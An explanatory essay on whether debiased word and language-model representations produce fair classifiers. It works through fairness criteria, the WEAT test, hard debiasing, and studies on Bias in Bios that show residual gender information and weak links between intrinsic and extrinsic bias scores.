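# Whether Debiased Representations Make Classifiers Fair, and How to Test Classifiers and Training Data for Residual Bias

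## From embedding to classifier: the basic terms and the argument for debiasing

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories. It might sort loan applicants by whether they are likely to repay, or biographies by occupation. Classifiers for text and images usually use a representation, or embedding, rather than the raw text or image. An embedding is a list of numbers that encodes a word, a text, an image or a person, and it comes from a model trained earlier on much more data. Embeddings reflect patterns in how people write about men and women, or about ethnic groups, and a classifier that uses them can make unequal decisions as a result.

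Researchers have therefore proposed many methods of debiasing, which is any change to a representation meant to remove or balance its link with a protected attribute. A protected attribute is the group membership, such as gender or race, used to judge fairness. A debiased representation gives a fair classifier only if many other conditions hold.

### From corpus to decision

The process starts with a corpus, a large collection of text not labelled for any particular task. A model trained on the corpus learns which words occur near each other and gives each word a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. These lists form an embedding. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding built from Google News articles that gives each of 3 million English words and terms a list of 300 numbers.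 Subtracting one list from another captures a relation between the two words. The difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen", and also to the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker".

Newer models encode whole documents at once, but the remaining steps have changed little. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) used 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy. They ran each applicant's résumé, essays, recommendation letters and transcripts through a commercial OpenAI embedding model, kept the first 250 numbers for each type of document and added some structured data, which turned each applicant into a list of about 1,000 numbers. They left out gender and other explicit demographic fields because a deployed admissions model probably could not legally use them.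 To create the labels, which are the answers a model learns from, they took the scores of 4 to 20 that admissions officers had given and added a bias of known size to study its effects. A ridge regression, which is a linear model with a penalty on large weights, was then trained to predict the label from the list. The decision step is to rank the applicants by predicted score and admit those at the top.

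In that example the embedding stays fixed and only the small model on top of it learns. The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training the pretrained model itself further on data from one task. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, attaching a classification layer and training for three passes over the task data. Fine-tuning changes the representation as well as the layer above it, so if a developer debiases a model and then fine-tunes it, the representation they deploy is not quite the one they debiased.

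### Intrinsic and extrinsic bias

Intrinsic bias is bias in the representation or pretrained model, before it is used for any task. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an embedding in which male words lie closer to words about careers and mathematics, and female words closer to words about family. Word association scores summarize such distances in a single number. Extrinsic bias is a difference between groups in a classifier's decisions or errors on a task. The paper's example is a hiring system with more false negatives for women than for men, which means it rejects qualified women more often than qualified men.

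In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) examined several open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download, and located the internal representation of a user's expertise. The user's gender, race and socioeconomic status shifted that representation even when tests of the models' outputs detected no disparity. Intervening directly on the representation changed the models' behaviour in a question-answering task and a hiring task, so the association can affect what the models do. Finding no disparity in a model's outputs is therefore weak evidence that its internal representations are unbiased.

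### The fairness criteria in one worked example

To call a classifier fair one needs a criterion. Write G for the group, Y for the true label (1 for positive, such as "qualified") and Ŷ for the classifier's decision. The base rate of a group is the share of its members with Y = 1. For two groups a and b, the criteria are these:

- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b). Both groups receive positive decisions at the same rate.
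- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b). Both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR), the share of true positives that the classifier finds.
- Equalized odds: equal opportunity holds, and so does P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = b), so that the false positive rates match too. Put differently, Ŷ is independent of G once Y is given.
- TPR gap: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a). Equal opportunity holds when the gap is zero.

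*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds as replacements for demographic parity. An invented set of applicants shows how the criteria differ.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and accepted | 40 | 12 |
| Unqualified | 50 | 80 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 10 | 8 |

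The base rates are 50% in group a and 20% in group b. The classifier accepts 50 people from group a and 20 from group b, so it misses demographic parity by 30 percentage points. The true positive rates are 40/50 = 80% and 12/20 = 60%, a TPR gap of −20 points, so the classifier fails equal opportunity. The false positive rates are 10/50 = 20% and 8/80 = 10%, so it also fails equalized odds, which requires both rates to be equal across groups.

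Suppose a developer now adjusts the classifier so that it accepts four more of the qualified people in group b. Both true positive rates are then 80%, so equal opportunity holds, but the false positive rates still differ. If the classifier also rejects five of the ten unqualified people it had accepted in group a, both false positive rates are 10% and equalized odds holds as well. The classifier now accepts 45% of group a and 24% of group b, so demographic parity still fails. A flawless classifier would have a larger gap, accepting 50% of group a and 20% of group b. Impossibility theorems generalize this kind of conflict.

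Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it forbids the perfect predictor and permits a firm to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. Their argument depends on Y being an adequate target. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, acknowledges that target variables often reflect existing inequality, and that equalizing error rates does no good if the target is inadequate. Someone who trusts the labels therefore has much more reason to prefer equalized odds than someone who thinks the 20% in group b is itself a product of unfair assessment.

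### Bias in Bios

Much of the evidence on debiasing comes from a single dataset. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) searched sixteen web crawls from 2014 to 2018 for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. After removing duplicates, they had 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, ranging from 1,406 rappers to 118,400 professors. The occupation in the first sentence is the label, and the classifier has to predict it from the rest of the biography, typically about seventy words. The gender signal is the pronoun, which De-Arteaga and colleagues treat as the subject's probable self-identified gender. Steed and colleagues note that nobody asked the subjects, and refer only to biographies with "she/her" or "he/him" pronouns.

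The original experiments compared three representations: a bag of words, which records only which words occur; the average of the word embeddings in the biography; and a recurrent neural network trained end to end on the task. For each occupation, the researchers subtracted the men's true positive rate from the women's. The gender that was scarce in an occupation had the lower rate. The correlation between the gap and the share of women in the occupation was 0.85 for the bag of words, 0.86 for the averaged embeddings and 0.82 for the network.

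Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The bag-of-words classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so women were only 11.6% of the surgeons it classified correctly. A recruiter who relied on it would draw up a shortlist even less balanced than the profession. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that a classifier worsens an existing imbalance in this way whenever the scarcer gender also has the lower true positive rate. In simulations where the people correctly recognised in one round became the candidates for the next, the imbalance grew with each round.

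Later work does not always report the gap in the same form, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. De-Arteaga and colleagues use a signed difference, which is −16.5 points for the surgeons. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) averages the absolute difference over all occupations, which discards the direction. Steed and colleagues divide one rate by the other, which gives about 0.77 for the surgeons.

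De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms" from every biography, a step they call scrubbing, and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy stayed roughly the same. The gaps shrank but remained very large for some occupations, and the correlations with the share of women were still 0.74, 0.71 and 0.74.

The scrubbed text still contained information about gender. Classifiers trained to predict gender from it were right 65.5% of the time with the bag of words and 68.2% with the neural network, on a sample where guessing would be right half the time. The sample had equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations, so the classifiers could not infer gender from occupation alone. The most predictive words were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female", and the occupation network gave more weight to "women" after scrubbing than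 before. It also gave that word some weight in occupations with little or no gap in true positive rates, so a classifier can use gender information without producing such a gap.

The classifiers of 2019 were small by present standards, but researchers still use the dataset. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) uses it as one of its tests of extrinsic bias. The finding about leftover gender has also held up. Isley and colleagues report that current text embeddings encode gender even after the explicit markers are removed.

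### The argument for debiasing

Scrubbing falls short on other data as well as biographies because of redundant encodings, which Hardt and colleagues describe as ways of predicting a protected attribute from the other features. *Classification* gives the example of a browsing history. A visit to one particular website is only faintly correlated with being female, but hundreds of such correlations together identify gender well. Deleting every word that correlates with gender would leave little text, so a natural alternative is to remove the group information from the numerical representation as a whole.

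Another argument for debiasing the representation is that it would only have to be done once for everyone who uses it. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) propose that an impartial party build a representation "sanitized" of group membership, on which a vendor can then train any classifier it likes. They wrote that such a representation could "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier". Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, start from the same situation, in which the maker of the representation does not know the objectives of the third parties who will use it. Bolukbasi and colleagues made a similar claim for word embeddings. They worried about a search engine that ranks John's page above Mary's for a query about computer science students when the pages differ only in the name,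 and they concluded that their debiased embeddings "can be used in applications without amplifying gender bias". More recently, Parihar and colleagues write that debiasing shared representations can directly benefit a broad range of later uses.

Spelled out, the inference from a debiased representation to a fair classifier has five premises.

1. Debiasing removes group information from the representation and does not merely hide it from the score in use.
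2. That score tracks what classifiers act on.
3. A classifier cannot recover what debiasing removed.
4. A classifier without group information meets the fairness criterion.
5. The labels and samples of the task add no bias of their own.

A classifier may be fair even if one of these is false. But then its fairness comes from luck or from something else the developer did, and the debiasing does not guarantee it.

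Premise 1 concerns only the representation and requires it to meet two aims set by Bolukbasi and colleagues. First, a neutral word such as "nurse" should be equally far from "he" and "she". Second, gender associations among neutral words, such as the one that puts "receptionist" nearer to "softball" than to "football", should shrink. A score that compares neutral words with gendered ones directly measures only the first.

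Premise 2 moves the argument from intrinsic to extrinsic bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no research confirming that less bias in an embedding means less bias in the applications built on it, although work on debiasing embeddings depended on this claim. The corresponding claim about pretrained language models is that stereotypes learned in pretraining carry over through fine-tuning into harmful behaviour on the task. Steed and colleagues named this the bias transfer hypothesis.

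Premise 3 must hold for every classifier that someone might train on the representation, including types more powerful than the one used to check that the information was gone. If the vendor fine-tunes the representation, the premise must also hold as the representation changes after the impartial party has finished with it.

Whether premise 4 holds depends on the fairness criterion. Let Z be the debiased representation. The rate of positive decisions in group g is the sum, over all values z, of P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = z) · P(Z = z | G = g). The first factor is the same for both groups because the classifier receives only Z. If the second factor is also the same for both groups, then so is the sum, and any classifier satisfies demographic parity. For equalized odds to follow, Z must instead have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same true label. De-Arteaga and colleagues apply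 this reasoning to scrubbing when they argue that the true positive rates would have been identical if scrubbing had left no difference between men's and women's biographies within an occupation.

Premise 5 is about the task data, which debiasing does not change. Label bias is a systematic, group-dependent error in the labels that a developer treats as true. Isley and colleagues cite an algorithm that used patients' predicted future health spending as a proxy for their medical need. White patients on average spend more than equally sick Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' need. The people in a dataset may also differ from those the classifier will judge. In Bias in Bios, the label is the occupation stated in a person's own biography, which leaves less room for prejudiced judgement than an admissions score or a past hiring decision. In admissions and hiring, the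 same doubtful labels are usually used both to train the classifier and to compute the true positive rates by which its fairness is judged.

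## Bias measured as word association, and what projection removes

Premise 1 is that debiasing removes group information rather than merely hiding it. Researchers have examined this premise most closely for word embeddings, where they usually measure bias with an association test and debias by deleting one direction from the embedding space.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) adapts the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. They are much quicker when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are swapped. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced reaction time with cosine similarity, which is 1 if two word vectors point the same way,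 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The test needs four lists of words. X and Y are lists of target words of equal length, for instance male names and female names. A and B are lists of attribute words, for instance words about careers and words about family. The association of one word w with the attributes is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B.

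The effect size then compares the two target lists:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together).

The permutation test for significance divides the target words into two lists of equal size in every possible way. The p-value is the share of these divisions that produce a larger difference in association than the original division.

As an example with invented numbers, let X be "engineer" and "mechanic", let Y be "nurse" and "receptionist", and let one attribute list contain only "he" and the other only "she".

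| Word | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | Association s |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| mechanic | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| nurse | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| receptionist | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

The mean association is 0.20 for X and −0.20 for Y. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.224, so d = 0.40 / 0.224 = 1.79, close to the maximum of 2. But four words can be divided into two lists of two in only six ways, so the most extreme division would come up by chance one time in six. With eight words in each list, there are 12,870 ways. The value of d also does not depend on the absolute strength of the associations. If all four were a tenth as large, the standard deviation would shrink with them and d would still be 1.79.

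Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on GloVe, a word embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words, with d = 1.81. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, with d = 1.41. In a related analysis, the gender association of 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in each occupation in the United States. The researchers warn that these effect sizes can't be interpreted like those in psychology, because the "subjects" are words.

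WEAT has known flaws. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved that with a single word in each list, d is always 2 or −2, however small the difference in similarity. They also showed that changing the attribute words can reverse the result. "Door" scored as more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Even a neutral word can get a nonzero score merely because one attribute word is more frequent than the other, since the cosine divides by the length of a word's vector and length varies with frequency.

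A further problem is that all vectors in newer models tend to point in roughly the same direction. In GPT-2, a language model from 2019, two randomly chosen vectors have an average cosine of 0.997. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) rescaled the embeddings of seven models so that they varied equally in all directions, then repeated ten standard tests on each. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. GPT-2's association of mathematics with men and the arts with women reversed sign, from −0.58 to 0.69. Word2vec, the older kind of embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues used, had almost the same career and family result (1.89 before, 1.81 after), but its results for mathematics and science lost significance.

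Researchers still use WEAT. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applies it to job postings with two current embedding models, Gemma and Qwen3, and finds that postings written in communal language are closer to female words. The paper treats this as indirect evidence about the chat models it studies, because the embedding models are separate. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that WEAT began as an indicator that text contains human biases and only later became a predictor of harm. Premise 2 addresses whether it does predict unfair decisions. Premise 1 requires only that a low score shows no more than that certain cosine similarities are balanced.

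### Hard debiasing, step by step

Bolukbasi and colleagues measured what they call direct bias, the average absolute cosine between neutral words and a single "gender direction". It was 0.08 for 327 occupation words in their Google News embedding. Their main method, hard debiasing, scales every word vector to length 1 and then applies three steps.

1. **Find the gender direction.** Take ten pairs such as she–he, woman–man and daughter–son, and subtract each pair's average from both of its members. The gender direction g is the direction in which the resulting vectors vary most, which statisticians call the first principal component. Using ten pairs evens out the quirks of individual words, such as "man" in "oh man!"
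2. **Neutralize.** For each neutral word w, compute its component along g, which is w · g, and subtract it: w becomes w − (w · g)g, rescaled to length 1.
3. **Equalize.** For each gendered pair, such as grandmother and grandfather, replace the parts that lie outside g with their average. Then give the two words components along g of equal size and opposite sign, again with total length 1.

After these steps, every neutral word is equally close to both members of an equalized pair, because the neutral word has no component along g and the two members differ only along g. "Babysit", which had been much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", ends up equally close to both. But the embedding also loses legitimate differences within a pair, such as the legal sense of "to grandfather a regulation".

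Someone also has to decide which words are neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to pick 218 gender-specific words, then trained a classifier on them to find others, for a total of 6,449 among 3 million words. They treated the rest as neutral.

Debiasing appeared to work. Crowd workers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped before debiasing and 6% after. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the debiased one with "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by less than half a point. The second aim was to shrink associations among neutral words. There was no ground truth for these, so the evidence was an example in which "receptionist" and "waitress" were no longer among the occupations closest to "softball" after debiasing.

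Suppose the cosine between "he" and "she" in the invented example is 0.5. Their difference then has length 1 and can serve as g, and each word's association s equals its component along g. Neutralizing sets all four associations to zero, so WEAT with these attribute words would detect no bias.

### What Gonen and Goldberg recovered

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, studied how the neutral words relate to each other. They tested the hard-debiased embedding and GN-GloVe, which Zhao and colleagues had trained in 2018 to concentrate gender information in the last coordinate so that users could drop that coordinate. They removed inherently gendered words such as "mother" and "queen" from both vocabularies, and labelled each remaining word male or female by the component it had along the gender direction before debiasing.

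In their clustering experiment, they used k-means, a standard algorithm, to sort the debiased vectors of the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two groups without labels. In another experiment, they trained a nonlinear classifier to predict each word's gender label, using 1,000 of the 5,000 most strongly gendered words, and tested it on the other 4,000. Guessing would be right half the time in either experiment.

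| | Clusters match gender | Classifier predicts gender |
|---|---|---|
| Google News embedding, original | 99.9% | 98.25% |
| Google News embedding, hard-debiased | 92.5% | 88.88% |
| GloVe, standard training | 100% | 98.65% |
| GN-GloVe | 85.6% | 96.53% |

They also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had been male words. In the hard-debiased embedding, this count still had a correlation of 0.686 with the word's original bias, compared with 0.741 before debiasing. When they ran association tests with first names instead of words like "girl" and "brother", female names were still significantly associated with family and the arts.

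Some of the remaining gender information may be ordinary meaning, but it still counts against premise 1, that the information is gone. The extreme female words in the original embedding included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the extreme male ones included "rookie" and "training_camp". An embedding that groups sports words together will group many male words together, and Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to keep such topical links. The figures also come from the most strongly gendered words, so they overstate what is recoverable from an average word. However, a classifier can exploit gendered topics as easily as gendered stereotypes. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a résumé classifier that never sees anyone's gender. It learns from past decisions to favour some implicitly male words, then extends the preference to words near them in the embedding.

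### Why the neighbourhoods survive

The cosine of two word vectors of length 1 is a sum over all the dimensions of the space, and the gender direction supplies one term, the product of the two words' components along g. In the invented example, suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a cosine of 0.60. The gender direction contributes (−0.30) × (−0.10) = 0.03. Removing it leaves 0.57, and rescaling both vectors to length 1 brings the cosine back to 0.60. If "nurse" and "engineer" start at 0.20, neutralizing raises their cosine to 0.32, but "nurse" is still almost twice as similar to "receptionist" as to "engineer".

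The gender components in real embeddings are usually smaller than these. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.08. Removing the component from a word with that cosine reduces its squared length by 0.64%, and removing it from two such words changes their similarity by about 0.01 at most. Nearly all of what makes "nurse" similar to "caregiver" and "teacher" lies in the other 299 dimensions. If those words appear in contexts more typical of women, their grouping still carries information about gender.

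This also explains the softball example. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender, but a large share of a small similarity is still a small amount. A contribution of 0.04 is two thirds of a similarity of 0.06 and only a fifteenth of a similarity of 0.60. Projecting out g can therefore remove most of the similarity between distant words while leaving close neighbours close.

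Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that projection can remove bias with respect to a chosen set of gendered word pairs. Embeddings such as GloVe implicitly approximate a table of how often each word occurs near each other word. Projection subtracts from the vector of every word outside the pairs its components along all the differences between the members of those pairs. If the approximation is exact, the new vectors correspond to a table in which each of these words occurs equally often near both members of every pair. Debiasing is then equivalent to training on a corpus that is unbiased with respect to those pairs.

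The guarantee covers only the word pairs in the set. An embedding debiased with "man" and "woman" may still be biased with respect to "policeman" and "policewoman", and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this may be why Gonen and Goldberg could still cluster words by gender. The theorem also requires keeping vectors at their original lengths and removing every difference between paired words. Hard debiasing, as published, rescales the vectors and removes only the main direction, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

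Removing more directions has limited benefit. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, removed principal components one after another from GloVe, word2vec and fastText. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variation among the gendered pairs, and removing it took direct bias almost to zero in all three embeddings. WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose again as more components were removed. Each removal also moved the vectors further from their original positions, and words tended to lose more of their original neighbours.

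Gender is also spread across several dimensions in newer kinds of representation. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) studies BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence, and finds five dimensions that each predict gender fairly well alone. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) reports a similar result for models that embed images and text together. Replacing the 100 most informative of 512 dimensions hardly reduced how accurately a linear classifier predicted race, gender or age from photographs of faces. Concept erasure methods were developed partly in response to this kind of failure, and they come with a proof that no linear classifier can recover the attribute.

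### When debiasing widened the gap

Leftover information matters for fairness only if a classifier uses it. Prost and colleagues tested this on Bias in Bios, using a recurrent neural network to predict occupation. The network read each biography through 100-dimensional GloVe vectors that stayed fixed during training, so any change in the embedding reached the classifier intact. They compared four versions of the input:

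- plain GloVe;
- plain GloVe with explicit gender words scrubbed from the text;
- GloVe after hard debiasing, which neutralizes the neutral words and keeps the gender component of words such as "she";
- GloVe after "strong debiasing", which treats every word as neutral, so that "he" and "she" end up with the same vector.

After training the networks, they fitted a probe, a logistic classifier that predicts the subject's gender from the network's last layer before the output. They also trained networks on embeddings that had gone through only one part of strong debiasing.

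| Input | Occupation accuracy | TPR gap | Gender probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GloVe | 0.818 | 0.091 | 0.86 |
| Scrubbed text | 0.804 | 0.070 | 0.68 |
| Debiased | 0.807 | 0.119 | 0.88 |
| Strongly debiased | 0.817 | 0.069 | 0.66 |
| Projection only | 0.815 | 0.103 | – |
| Equalization only | 0.817 | 0.080 | – |

Debiasing made the classifier less fair and less accurate. The gap grew from 0.091 to 0.119, an increase of 31%, although the paper's text gives 20%.

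Prost and colleagues propose that hard debiasing removes noise that masks the gender signal in biographies. They defined a biography's gender component as the average component of its words along the gender direction, with negative values meaning male. Men's biographies averaged −0.166 and women's −0.138, but both groups varied so much that they overlapped heavily. The gender-specific words alone separated men from women clearly. Neutral words, which make up about 95% of a biography, averaged −0.159 for men and −0.148 for women, a small difference within a wide spread. In plain GloVe, then, the neutral words are the noise that masks the gendered ones. Hard debiasing sets the gender component of the neutral words to zero and keeps that of the gendered words.

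The account explains the direction of the change better than its size. The probe was already right 86% of the time with plain GloVe and improved by only two points, while the gap grew by almost a third. A recurrent network can also pick out the word "she" without averaging over the whole text. Prost and colleagues report one figure per condition and no error range, so part of the gap's growth may be due to chance.

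The last two rows of the table show the steps of strong debiasing separately. Projecting every word away from the gender direction, including "he" and "she", made the gap larger than with plain GloVe. Equalization alone, which here means giving both members of each pair their average vector, reduced the gap to 0.080. This is probably because "he" and "she" differ in more than the shared gender direction, so a network can still learn to tell them apart after projection, but not after equalization gives them the same vector.

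### What strong debiasing left in place

A defender of debiasing can reply that strong debiasing worked. It reduced the gap by about a quarter and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. On this view, the standard method was flawed because it protected the gendered words, which makes sense for analogies but not for classifiers.

The reply is right about where the fault lay. But strong debiasing improves fairness by about the same amount as deleting the gendered words. The gaps are 0.069 and 0.070, so three quarters of the original gap remains. Strong debiasing is more accurate than deletion because the network still receives a vector in place of "she" and can still interpret the sentence.

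The neutral words are a likely source of the remaining bias. Strong debiasing changes them exactly as hard debiasing does. The two methods differ only in how they treat gendered words, which Gonen and Goldberg removed from their vocabulary before clustering. They used a different embedding, but the same arithmetic applies here, so words that tend to appear in women's biographies stay close to each other.

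With an accuracy of 0.66, the probe found little gender information beyond what a person's occupation implies. In the counts that Prost and colleagues publish, always guessing the majority gender would be right about 54% of the time, and guessing the more common gender in each person's true occupation would be right about 63% of the time. A network that predicts occupations well must encode enough information to guess gender with close to 63% accuracy. The drop from 0.86 is therefore real, at least for a linear probe on the last layer.

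The average gap in true positive rates between men and women does not fall to zero. If the last layer held no information about gender beyond what the true occupation implies, these rates would be equal apart from sampling error. Sampling error inflates the average because absolute differences cannot cancel out and some groups are tiny. A test set with 15% of the data holds about 20 female rappers. But De-Arteaga and colleagues had already found that gender can be predicted from scrubbed biographies well above chance, even in a sample balanced by gender within each occupation. A linear probe with an accuracy near 0.63 can miss such differences, which may be concentrated in a few occupations.

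### Language models, and scores that disagree

Prost and colleagues worked with fixed word vectors. In *How Far Can It Go?* (2023), Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues asked the same question about BERT and ALBERT, two language models that developers fine-tune for each task. They compared three ways to debias the pretrained model. Counterfactual data augmentation trains it on text with its gendered words swapped. Context-debias retrains it until the vectors of stereotyped words such as "nurse" are at right angles to those of gendered words such as "she". Sent-debias applies the projection of Bolukbasi and colleagues to the model's output vectors.

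They scored each model with two common measures of intrinsic bias. SEAT is a version of WEAT for models whose vectors depend on context. The log probability bias score (LPBS) compares how readily the model fills the blank in a sentence like "_ is a doctor" with a male or a female word. They also built a probe, which learned to tell male from female on gendered words and then had to classify stereotyped words in sentences that contained no gendered ones. An accuracy of 0.5 would mean that the stereotype had gone. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on biographies from 14 occupations, the seven with the most women and the seven with the most men. These are the results for the larger version of BERT:

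| Model | SEAT effect size | LPBS | Probe accuracy on stereotyped words | TPR gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.675 | 1.301 | 0.78 | 0.135 |
| Context-debias | 0.260 | 1.650 | 0.62 | 0.140 |
| Sent-debias | 1.675 | 0.514 | 0.76 | 0.132 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 1.148 | 0.409 | 0.75 | 0.132 |

Context-debias nearly eliminated the bias measured by SEAT but increased the bias measured by LPBS. Sent-debias had no effect on the SEAT result and removed most of the bias measured by LPBS. A developer could report success or failure for either method by choosing the measure. The low SEAT score of Context-debias is expected because SEAT is computed from cosines between stereotyped and gendered words, which the method trains towards zero. Tokpo and colleagues also consider LPBS a poor fit for Sent-debias, because in that test the method alters the gendered words instead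 of the stereotyped ones. A variant of LPBS designed to avoid this problem still fell from 0.886 to 0.322 after Sent-debias.

Sent-debias barely lowered the probe's accuracy, from 0.78 to 0.76, but it cut the probe's average confidence, measured as the distance of its predictions from 50%, from 0.20 to 0.02. The signal became much weaker but kept its direction. This offers little protection, because a classifier trained on the vectors can make up for a weak signal with a large weight.

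Context-debias removed more, with a probe accuracy of 0.62, yet its TPR gap was no smaller than the original model's. None of the three methods changed the gap by more than 0.005, and the figures varied by 0.02 to 0.03 across ten rounds of training and testing. Changing the task data changed the gap slightly more, though still within that variation. Fine-tuning the original BERT on biographies with the gendered words deleted gave a gap of 0.125, and adding copies with those words swapped gave 0.122.

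Sent-debias made the classifier much less sensitive to gendered words such as "he" and "she". Tokpo and colleagues swapped these words in each test biography and recorded how much the predicted probability changed. The average change was 0.051 for the original BERT and 0.007 after Sent-debias. The TPR gap, however, barely changed, going from 0.135 to 0.132.

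## Whether association scores predict unfair classification

Premise 2 is that a representation's bias score predicts how unfairly classifiers trained on it will treat different groups. The results for debiased BERT models count against this premise, but they cover only a few models and one dataset. Other researchers have compared many models with different bias scores to check whether those with the worst scores also treat groups most unequally.

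### Embeddings made more and less biased

In the earliest of these studies, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained embeddings with word2vec and with fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling, and computed their WEAT scores. They then froze each embedding, trained a task model on top, and measured the gaps between groups in recall (the true positive rate) and precision (the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct).

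To get a wide range of scores, they made some embeddings more biased and others less, using two methods. The first was to rebalance the corpus before training. Deleting sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" reduces bias, and deleting sentences that defy the stereotype increases it. The second was Attract-Repel, an algorithm that moves chosen pairs of vectors together or apart after training, for instance "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst". They avoided projection because it leaves a word's neighbours in place, so they expected it to change WEAT and little else. Using a wide range of scores and avoiding projection made the test fairly favourable to the premise.

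There were two tasks. Coreference resolution means working out which earlier word a pronoun refers to, and the test sentences came from WinoBias, a set built around occupational stereotypes. The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. The researchers labelled ten thousand English test tweets by whether they targeted men, women or neither. Across hundreds of trained models, they found no correlation that held in all conditions. These are some of the results:

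| Task and embeddings | Gap | Correlation with WEAT |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, word2vec | Precision and recall | Moderate, positive |
| English coreference, fastText | Precision and recall | None |
| English hate speech, Attract-Repel only | Recall | Moderate, positive |
| English hate speech, rebalanced corpus only | Recall | Moderate, negative |
| Spanish hate speech against women, fastText | Precision | Moderate, negative |

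The English hate speech results pose the most difficulty for a developer. Lowering WEAT with Attract-Repel and lowering it with rebalancing moved the recall gap in opposite directions, and the two trends cancelled out when the results were pooled. The precision gap also depended on the embedding algorithm. Before any modification, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec.

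The Spanish results are weaker evidence because there were fewer data points and the word lists needed rebuilding. In the existing translation of WEAT, nearly all the nouns for science and for the arts were grammatically feminine, and words that share a grammatical gender have more similar embeddings whatever they mean. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced the nouns with adjectives that have both masculine and feminine forms.

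### Whether the two scores measured the same bias

Katô and Miyao (2024) raise the main objection to this study in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*: its WEAT word lists did not match the biases measured in its classification tasks. One list measures whether mathematics is associated with men and the arts with women, while WinoBias covers occupations such as doctor and secretary. Both are gender bias, but an embedding could improve on one and not the other. The mismatch was worse for English hate speech, where the study compared lists about careers, science and the arts with errors on abusive tweets. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues themselves considered coreference the closest match to WEAT, and they found their clearest positive correlation there.

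Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, had already tried aligning the intrinsic and extrinsic measures. They fine-tuned 19 pretrained language models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, to detect toxic comments or hate speech. Their extrinsic measure was how much the false positive rate varied between groups, so a detector scored badly if it flagged harmless comments about some religions more often than those about others. Their intrinsic measure was CEAT, another adaptation of WEAT to language models, which they used first with its usual pleasant and unpleasant words and then with toxic and non-toxic words picked from the toxic comments dataset.

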